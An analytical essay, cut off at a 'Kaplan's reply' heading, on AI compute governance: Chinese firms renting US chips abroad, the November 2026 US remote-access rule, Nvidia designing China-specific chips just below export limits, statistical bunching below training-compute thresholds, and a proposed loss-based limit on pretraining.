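No public figure exists for how much US compute China rents remotely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if cloud companies track the total, they do not publish it or, as far as the author knows, share it with the US government. Researchers have to infer it from data-centre tenants or from estimates of China's total compute.

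Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that 32% of the live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover data-centre capacity in general, so they are only a rough guide to the number of AI chips.

Garcia Herrero also cites an IFP estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. About two thirds of this overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15% of all the compute China uses.

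ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If 23% of this is abroad, that is about 640,000 H100-equivalents, or 410,000 to 1.1 million across ChinaTalk's range. The two estimates may not count the same chips, so these figures are only rough.

The leakage rate is the share of the compute lost to the controls that Chinese firms replace by renting abroad. Calculating it from the 23% requires an estimate of how much compute they would have had without the controls. Suppose they now have 77 units at home and 23 abroad, and would have rented nothing abroad if they could have bought chips freely. If they would have had 200 units at home, the controls removed 123 and renting replaced 23 of them, so the leakage rate is 19%. If they would have had 500, the rate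 is about 5%. Rented compute can matter a great deal to Chinese labs even if it replaces only a small part of what they lose to the controls.

### Megaspeed and the difference between renting and smuggling

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A separate report by The Information, linked in its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, puts the connected chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. The two figures may cover different transactions.

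The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026).

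Megaspeed illustrates a difficulty in enforcing the controls. Until November, a data-centre company in Southeast Asia could lawfully let a Chinese customer use its chips over a network, but needed a licence to send the same chips to China. Both could begin with the same lawful purchase, so the original export papers would not show whether the company would keep the chips or send them to China.

Some servers evidently went on to China. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000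 for servers from Indonesia and Malaysia suggest that many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026.

The inference from prices is reasonable, but it cannot show how many of the servers were illegal. A rule on renting also would not cover any of them that are already in China.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so BIS could put it into force before hearing public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

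Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12,000,000 across the chips that provide the access.

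An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s. Training DeepSeek's V3 on that many chips would have taken about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years at 40% of their top speed. The threshold is therefore far below what a lab needs to train a frontier model, but high enough for many experiments.

Most commercial AI data centres exceed the threshold, and Garcia Herrero writes that it covers almost any of them. Introl gives the example of the Chinese company INF Tech, which rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, the total would be three times the threshold.

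BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one customer's chips between them. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 500 H100s in each of two Malaysian data centres. Each provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the two are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the supplier needs a licence.

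The same lab might be able to rent 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. It could not easily combine them for a large training run, but it could use them to run separate experiments or serve customers. The rule is therefore much better suited to preventing large training runs than to preventing research on efficient methods, many of which researchers discovered with little compute.

Chips that left the United States years ago are harder to control. If a data centre starts serving Chinese firms above the threshold after it receives its chips, the owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may, according to the rule, "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that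 plans to buy newer chips, but one that expects to earn enough from the chips it already has may care less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely than elsewhere to reach forbidden users. This applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt as long as suppliers file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. But the exemption covers only the country requirement, so the American company's suppliers would still need a licence if the company planned to serve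 Chinese firms above the threshold.

The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could let some restricted work through, because an inspector may find it hard to tell what a large Chinese internet company is running on rented chips.

Data centres in the United States are a larger gap. The Carnegie Endowment notes that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if it is a subsidiary of a foreign company. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If many did, leakage would continue, although the US government could monitor these data centres more closely than those in Malaysia and shut them down more easily.

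### The first effects

Chinese companies began to respond before the rule existed. On 12 November, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that they were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres because they feared tighter controls (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). If those people were right, the prospect of a rule briefly increased the foreign chip rentals it was meant to stop.

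Some suppliers then went further than the rule requires. CNBC reported that some sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (as cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows access up to the threshold, and Nvidia's own earlier limit was half of a customer's chips. A seller that wrongly judges a customer to be below the threshold risks a penalty, while one that refuses loses only a sale, so sellers have good reason to be overcautious.

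Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Thousands of B300s, recent Nvidia chips meant for Chinese customers, are up for sale, and data centres in Asia are looking for American customers. The price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Falling demand for AI computing in general could also explain such a small drop. But if the rule is responsible, it widens the compute gap both by taking chips away from Chinese labs and by making them cheaper for everyone else.

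Governments partly determine how long these effects last. China has threatened countermeasures, and Garcia Herrero notes that its trade truce with the United States ends on 10 January 2027. Singapore's ministries told companies that they "do not condone" using ties to the country to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). This suggests cooperation from at least Singapore, where Megaspeed is based.

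### Whether the rule delays Chinese models

If Tencent, Alibaba or Z.ai release models later than planned this winter, the loss of rented chips will be an obvious explanation, but they may also be less able to distill American models. US agencies made their accusations of distillation only two months before the rule, and American labs have their own reasons to block the practice.

The timing of a delay can help show whether the rule caused it. Existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February while they apply for licences, so the rule should not yet have interrupted many training runs. If a model due in November or December came out late, something else is the more likely cause, unless its developer was waiting for new servers that suppliers refused to ship. The rule would be a more likely cause of delays after February.

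The kind of work that falls behind can also help show which restriction is slowing a lab. A lab that loses chips has to shorten its pretraining, run fewer experiments or limit customers' use of its models. Losing access to American models' outputs leaves a lab with less material for the later stages of training, so it has to use more of its own compute to produce a substitute. Limits on distillation can therefore look like a chip shortage, and each restriction worsens the effects of the other.

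Comparing labs could separate the effect of the rule from that of distillation. Suppose labs that train entirely in China release their next models two months late, while similar labs that relied on Malaysian data centres are five months late. If both groups used distillation equally, the rule would account for roughly three months of the second group's delay. The estimate would be only approximate, because labs that rent abroad tend to be large companies that differ from the others in many other ways.

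Chinese chips can't quickly fill the gap. Garcia Herrero writes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below the H100, so a lab would need 220 to 400 of them to replace 100 rented H100s. It would also compete for them with every other Chinese lab that had lost access. SemiAnalysis expects some labs to train in China and serve customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would make sense, because a lab can split customer requests among many small data centres.

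### How leakage changes an overhang

Leakage makes an export control less effective, but it also leaves less capability to be released later. Suppose Chinese labs would have 100 units of compute without a control, and the control would cut this to 20 if nothing leaked. Leakage gives back some of the 80 units that the control would otherwise remove.

| Leakage rate | Compute under the control | Increase if the control ends completely |
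|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 times |
| 25% | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 100 | none |

Critics of export controls cannot consistently argue both that the controls leak too much to achieve anything and that they store up a large jump in compute. Controls that leak heavily could still do other harm, for example by encouraging China to build its own chip industry. Leakage also weakens the incentive to find methods that use less compute.

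By the same arithmetic, a rule that stops leakage creates an overhang. If the November rule lowered the leakage rate from 25% to 5%, the labs' compute would fall from 40 units to 24. Ending every control would then multiply their compute by about 4.2 instead of 2.5. Ending only the new rule would multiply it by about 1.7, returning it to 40 units.

The published estimates suggest a smaller effect. If Chinese labs lost all the compute they rent abroad, 23% of their total, and replaced none of it, regaining it would multiply their compute by 1.3. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and at that rate a 1.3-fold increase takes about four months. The jump could be much larger for an individual lab. Garcia Herrero thinks China would lose mainly training capacity. A lab that did half its training abroad would double its training compute when access returned.

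This kind of overhang can be released unusually fast. When a government lifts a ban on chip exports, someone still has to ship, install and find power for the chips. A rented data centre is already running, so a Chinese lab could start using it again within days if the two governments made a deal. But the owner will not leave the chips idle. Once it has sold them or signed a long contract with an American customer, the Chinese lab has to wait or outbid someone. The overhang is therefore probably largest in the first months after the cut-off, before owners have found other tenants.

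### A cap on a country's own labs

So far, the restricted firms have been foreign. If a government capped the compute its own labs could use, labs would try to train abroad the models they could not train at home.

How easily American labs could avoid a compute cap by training abroad depends on what the cap applies to. If the United States banned large training runs on its territory, an American lab could rent or build a data centre in another country and run the same project from California with almost no staff having to move, as Chinese labs have done with data centres in Malaysia. If the ban applied to every company with an American headquarters or parent, wherever its chips were, moving the chips abroad would not get around it. Officials could model such a ban on the November rule, which already defines Chinese firms by headquarters or parent.

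The lab's owners could then move the company itself, which is much harder. They would need to persuade researchers to emigrate, move the model's parameters abroad and find enough chips. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The US government could forbid these companies to help the lab. American firms also design nearly all new chips, so the government could use export controls to withhold them.

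A model's parameters are easier to move than chips because they are only a large file. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced an export control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. The government's demand for licences from Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that it could still stop a lab from sending an advanced model to a new company abroad.

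American labs would therefore struggle to escape a company-wide American cap if the government was determined to enforce it. A smaller country has much less power to prevent an escape. If France capped training on its territory, Mistral could rent chips in the United States. If the cap also covered Mistral's training abroad, the company could not use those chips, but France would have no control over chips that a successor firm could buy elsewhere.

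Training can also leak abroad without any lab moving. When a country burns less oil because of a carbon tax, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if capped American labs bought fewer chips, foreign labs could buy chips more cheaply. This may already be happening on a small scale with the B300s that Chinese tenants gave up. Customers who wanted better models than the capped labs could offer would also buy from foreign competitors. Suppose a cap prevents 100 units of training in the United States. If American labs do 5 of those units abroad and foreign labs do 25 more than they otherwise would, the leakage rate is 30%, and most of the leakage comes from companies that the cap never covered.

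Export controls on chips would limit this second kind of leakage too, but only while foreign labs depended on American hardware. Over several years, cheaper chips and new customers would help those labs catch up, unless their governments agreed to a similar cap. If the cap left American companies free to buy chips for other work, they would keep accumulating them. The American overhang would then be largest when foreign competition gave the government the strongest reason to lift the cap.

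## Whether developers stay just below compute thresholds

A company can avoid a compute limit without moving anything abroad by designing a chip or planning a training run that falls just below it. If many AI labs did this, they would be holding back capability they could add quickly once they decided to cross the limit. Economists have methods for detecting this kind of behaviour in tax records.

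### Bunching in tax records

Bunching occurs when a legal threshold causes an excess of cases just below it and a shortage just above it. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews studies of kinks, where the tax rate on additional income changes, and notches, where the whole tax bill jumps. A compute threshold is a notch, because a developer that exceeds it by a single operation takes on all the duties.

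Pakistan's income tax used to have many notches, where a slightly higher income raised the tax rate on all of a person's income. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 7% above 100,000 rupees. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 101,000 keeps 93,930. Anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 102,150 would keep more by earning exactly 100,000, so nobody should have an income in that range.

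Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined Pakistani tax records from 2006 to 2008 and found large excesses of taxpayers just below the notches and shortages just above them. But there were still taxpayers in the ranges that should have been empty. About 90% of the wage earners in those ranges had failed to respond to the notches, as had 50% to 80% of the self-employed. People with more experience of filing taxes made this mistake less often. A small excess below a threshold can therefore mean that people are unaware of the threshold or cannot easily adjust, even with a strong reason to.

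The width of the gap depends on the cost of the duties and the value of extra compute. Suppose the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP cost a lab $2 million, and each additional 10^24 FLOP is worth $1 million after expenses. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the lab worse off than a run of exactly 10^25, so the lab should either stay at 10^25 FLOP or go beyond 1.2 × 10^25.

To measure bunching, researchers sort cases into narrow bins, set aside the bins near the threshold and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many cases would fall near the threshold if the threshold did not exist. The table applies this method to invented training runs.

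| Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Runs observed | Runs expected from the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| 10–11 | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| 11–12 | 11 | 16 | −5 |
| 12–13 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 13–14 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

There are 15 more training runs than expected just below the threshold and 15 fewer just above it, which suggests that 15 labs shrank their runs. Another 19 labs stayed just above the threshold, in a range that none of them should have chosen. If they had also shrunk their runs, the excess below the threshold would have been 34.

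Other causes, such as a preference for round numbers like 10^25, can produce a similar pattern. Kleven and Waseem had to allow for this preference in Pakistan, where incomes also clustered at round numbers. A researcher could check whether training runs cluster as much at 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, where no law sets a threshold.

False reporting is another possible cause. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at one point in a US tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Developers report their own training compute, so an excess of runs just below a threshold might consist of larger runs whose compute was understated.

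Officials may also have chosen thresholds to fit existing cases. Nvidia's A100 chip has a TPP of about 4,990, which is 4% above the limit of 4,800 that the US government set in 2022. The A100 was on sale before the rule, so its closeness to the limit reflects the officials' choice, not Nvidia's.

Even when bunching is real, the strength of the response remains uncertain. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2017) that researchers cannot infer how strongly people respond to taxes from the amount of bunching without making assumptions about how people differ. In the invented example, the estimate depends on how accurately the curve represents the runs labs would have chosen without the law.

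### Chips designed to fit the US limits

The best evidence of companies staying just below a compute limit comes from chips. The October 2022 export rule applied to a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. Nvidia could therefore keep a chip on sale in China by lowering either number. Cutting the H100's TPP from about 15,800 to below 4,800 would have reduced its speed by more than two thirds. Nvidia instead slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the otherwise nearly identical chips as the A800 and H800.

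In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for links between chips. It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from buying larger numbers of weaker chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials probably wanted to lower the limit on total processing performance (TPP) to 1,600, but that alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. They therefore added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres and is usually higher in newer designs.

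Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to ship a data-centre chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. They had to notify the government before shipping somewhat weaker chips, and officials had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. These were chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

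Nvidia's next data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, fell below even the notification limits, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

| Chip | Rule | Limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H800 | 2022 | Links of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2023 | TPP of 2,400; density of 3.2 | 2,368; 2.9 |
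| L20 | 2023 | Density of 3.2 | 3.13 |
| L2 | 2023 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 2023 | TPP of 4,800 | 4,707 |

The RTX 4090D replaced a gaming chip that exceeded the US export limit by 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs* quotes SemiAnalysis as writing that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" with the H20, L20 and L2.

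The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but has only 15% of its TPP, so its performance density is low. Nvidia did not have to reduce the H20's memory, because the 2023 limits did not cover memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80, and its memory is also faster (Somala, *Ban the H20*). For some uses, a trained model can produce up to 20% more text per second on an H20 than on an H100. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

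It is clear without statistical analysis that Nvidia designed chips to stay just below the export limits. It made special versions for China, and their public specifications show that several fall within 4% of a limit. Nvidia also had a very strong incentive, since a chip above the limit was nearly impossible to sell there.

Officials responded by dropping the test for links and adding a density limit. They told reporters that the density limit would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the test for links was enough to capture both chips, because their TPP was already above 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the density limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds", but Nvidia almost immediately designed new chips that fell below it. In April 2025 the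 government stopped sales of the H20 even though it met the published limits. Suppliers now have a similar reason to keep rental contracts below the limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Training runs near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Training runs are much harder to study, because developers often keep their compute secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of them.

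| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.25 to 2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 3.2 to 5 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 5 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Labs do not appear to be staying just below the compute thresholds. Six of the 25 models are just above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, within about 20% of it, where there should be few if labs were avoiding it. Labs staying below the American threshold of 10^26 would also produce a cluster of models just under it, and there is none.

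The list stops in mid-2025, before the European and Californian duties began, so these figures do not show that labs ignore the thresholds. The only earlier duty, to report runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, ended in January 2025. The list is more useful as a baseline. If the group just above 10^25 operations shrinks in later years while a group just below it grows, that would be evidence of bunching.

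Errors in the estimates could hide such a change. When a developer hasn't published enough information, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Suppose ten labs each train a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If half the estimates are too low by that factor and half too high, five models will appear at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP and five at 2.1 × 10^25, so the estimates will not show the cluster.

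For some models, estimation error can change which side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold they are placed on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but an estimate based on its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25. Inflection AI reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI put the model at 10^25 FLOP instead, because it performed better than Inflection-2, which the company had reported training with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI expects the most confident estimates in its wider database to be accurate within a factor of three, and the speculative ones within a factor of 30.

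Uncertainty can also create the appearance of bunching just below a threshold. Epoch AI counts another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they are above it. It grouped these models together because it could not tell how close they were to the threshold.

A developer's published details may not be enough to show which side of a threshold a model is on. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. DeepSeek's figure for the operations V3 needed per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, and so 1.1 × 10^25 for V4-Pro. A common shortcut, six operations for every parameter used on every token, gives 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 and 9.9 × 10^24 for V4-Pro. V4-Pro could therefore be on either side of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign that DeepSeek was aiming for it.

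More evidence on whether developers stay just below thresholds should be available soon. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of them will probably be far above that threshold, so the informative cases will come from smaller developers deciding whether to cross it for the first time.

### Whether the duties are worth avoiding

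A lab gives up little by staying below a threshold if its planned training run would exceed it only slightly. A lab planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid the European duties by cutting its compute by a sixth, to the threshold of 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better methods will make up for that cut in about two months. A lab planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 80%, which would take almost a year and a half to make up at the same rate. xAI's Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the European threshold.

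Compliance costs also matter less in larger projects. At the price DeepSeek gave for V3's final training run, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million and 10^26 about $150 million. If the duties cost $2 million a year in staff and outside testing, they would be a noticeable expense for the smaller project but a minor one for the larger. A developer with one model already above the threshold has paid for much of what it needs to comply, so it has less reason to keep its next model under the threshold.

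The laws reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. A lab that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP cannot be sure of avoiding the EU's duties, because the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties, so they have less reason to stay below the threshold, while larger companies can more easily afford to comply.

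Bunching just below 10^25 FLOP is therefore plausible among medium-sized labs that sell in Europe and would otherwise have trained slightly larger models. Leading labs are unlikely to bunch below either threshold.

### What developers have to count

Labs can stay just below a threshold only if they know what counts towards it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. Under the EU AI Act, however, developers must add up the compute used in all activities intended to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model).

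Suppose a lab uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total under the EU AI Act is 1.05 × 10^25, so the lab must notify the Commission. A public database that counts only pretraining would list the model at 8 × 10^24, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the lab had stayed below the 10^25 threshold.

California's law also counts later training, but it does not mention synthetic data. A lab that used ten times as much compute, divided in the same way, would be below the threshold without synthetic data, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and above it with synthetic data, at 1.05 × 10^26.

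Modified models need a separate rule, since thousands of people may make small changes to one large open model. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

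This fraction creates another threshold that developers can stay below. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the model without reaching this threshold, but it would need to notify the Commission if it trained a new model with the same amount.

Estimates of training compute leave some compute out. Developers do not count the compute they use to answer customers after release, which Pistillo and colleagues say can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A lab that trains on a rival's outputs usually cannot know how much compute the rival's model took. The estimates also normally exclude failed experiments on other models, even if the lab learned from them.

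### Whether bunching creates an overhang

A lab just below a threshold can cross it quickly, but the jump is usually small. If the lab had cut its run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, restoring the original size would multiply its compute by 1.2. That is about one month of progress in the earlier example of a three-year cap, where effective compute would grow ninefold a year without the cap.

The jump would be larger if the lab stayed at the line for years while its supply of chips grew. If the supply tripled every year, after three years the lab could train a model with 27 times as much compute, just as it could after a cap was lifted. But unlike a cap, a threshold allows the larger run and only adds duties to it, so the lab could cross without waiting for a government to change the law. The cost of the duties stays roughly the same while the value of the forgone compute rises, so the lab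 would normally cross long before it had accumulated so many unused chips.

A tax threshold in Finland suggests that the effects can still last. From 1973 to 2009, firms whose annual capital depreciation exceeded a certain amount (€50,500 in the final years) paid a higher payroll tax rate. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that this reduced the number of firms above the threshold by about 18%, and that the reduction extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. A firm that stayed small one year started the next from a lower base, so the lost growth accumulated.

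After Finland abolished the threshold, the number of larger firms rose gradually, and the change was still visible in 2015. The firms had not been storing unused machinery while they stayed below the threshold, so they had to invest and hire before they could grow. A lab that had avoided a compute threshold might similarly lack the revenue, staff and experience with larger runs that it would have gained by crossing earlier. It could still expand faster than a Finnish manufacturer if it already had the chips or could rent them.

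Chips that fall below export limits shrink the regional overhang, because restricted labs can use them while the limits apply. The H800 already matched the H100's computing speed, so a Chinese lab with H800s would mainly have gained faster connections between chips from the same number of H100s. A lab with the much slower H20s had more to gain. So when the US government tightened the limits in 2023, it also increased the compute Chinese labs could suddenly gain if it later lifted them.

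## Why a limit on one input moves effort to others

A lab that reaches a limit on one input can keep improving its models with inputs the limit does not cover. Most proposed limits apply to pretraining, the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs would lead to more capable AI, just when companies were turning to other methods.

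After pretraining, a lab can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. It can also distil a stronger model into a new one, or let a finished model use more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer. The lab can also pretrain on better data if the limit counts FLOP, but if the limit applies to the pretrained model's performance, better data only brings the lab to the limit sooner.

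### A limit on pretraining in numbers

Suppose a lab's best model scores 100 on a capability test. In a normal year, better pretraining adds 6 points and better post-training (reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining) adds another 6. Developers then agree not to release or use any model with better pretraining than today's.

The lab moves half of its pretraining effort to post-training, which now adds 7 points a year. With the other half, it still finds pretraining improvements worth 3 points a year, but it is not allowed to use them.

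| Years under the limit | Score without the limit | Score under the limit | Unused pretraining gains | Score if the limit ends now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 107 | 3 | 110 |
| 2 | 124 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| 3 | 136 | 121 | 9 | 130 |

Capability keeps rising under the limit, at a little over half the normal speed. When the limit ends after three years, the score jumps by 9 points, or nine months of normal progress. The lab is still half a year behind where it would have been without the limit. If the lab had not moved any effort, its model would have reached only 118, and the jump would have been 18 points.

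The jump is larger if some of the effort can move back to pretraining. Researchers cannot make up three years of missed pretraining work in a week, but a lab can reassign chips within days. If half of the normal gain from pretraining comes from extra chips and half from better methods, the lab could gain 13.5 points instead of 9 when the limit ends. It would need some of those chips to repeat its reinforcement learning on the new model.

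### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested limits of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. These "common limits" would be based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He did not specify who would judge compliance. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, OpenAI employees said afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

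Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Models that predict text better have lower loss. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the last column converts them into the probability the model typically gave to the right token.

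| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, and that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces. He adds that loss would remain a usable measure no matter how much of the research AI systems do.

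Unlike a count of FLOP, loss also reflects algorithmic efficiency. A lab that doubles its efficiency can train a better model under a compute cap, but under a loss limit it can only reach the same loss with half the compute. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave this as a personal reason for preferring loss to compute. In a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the employee wrote that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

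Anthropic has since provided evidence for this view. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A compute cap at 10^26, the threshold in California's law, would not have stopped those models.

### Kaplan's reply

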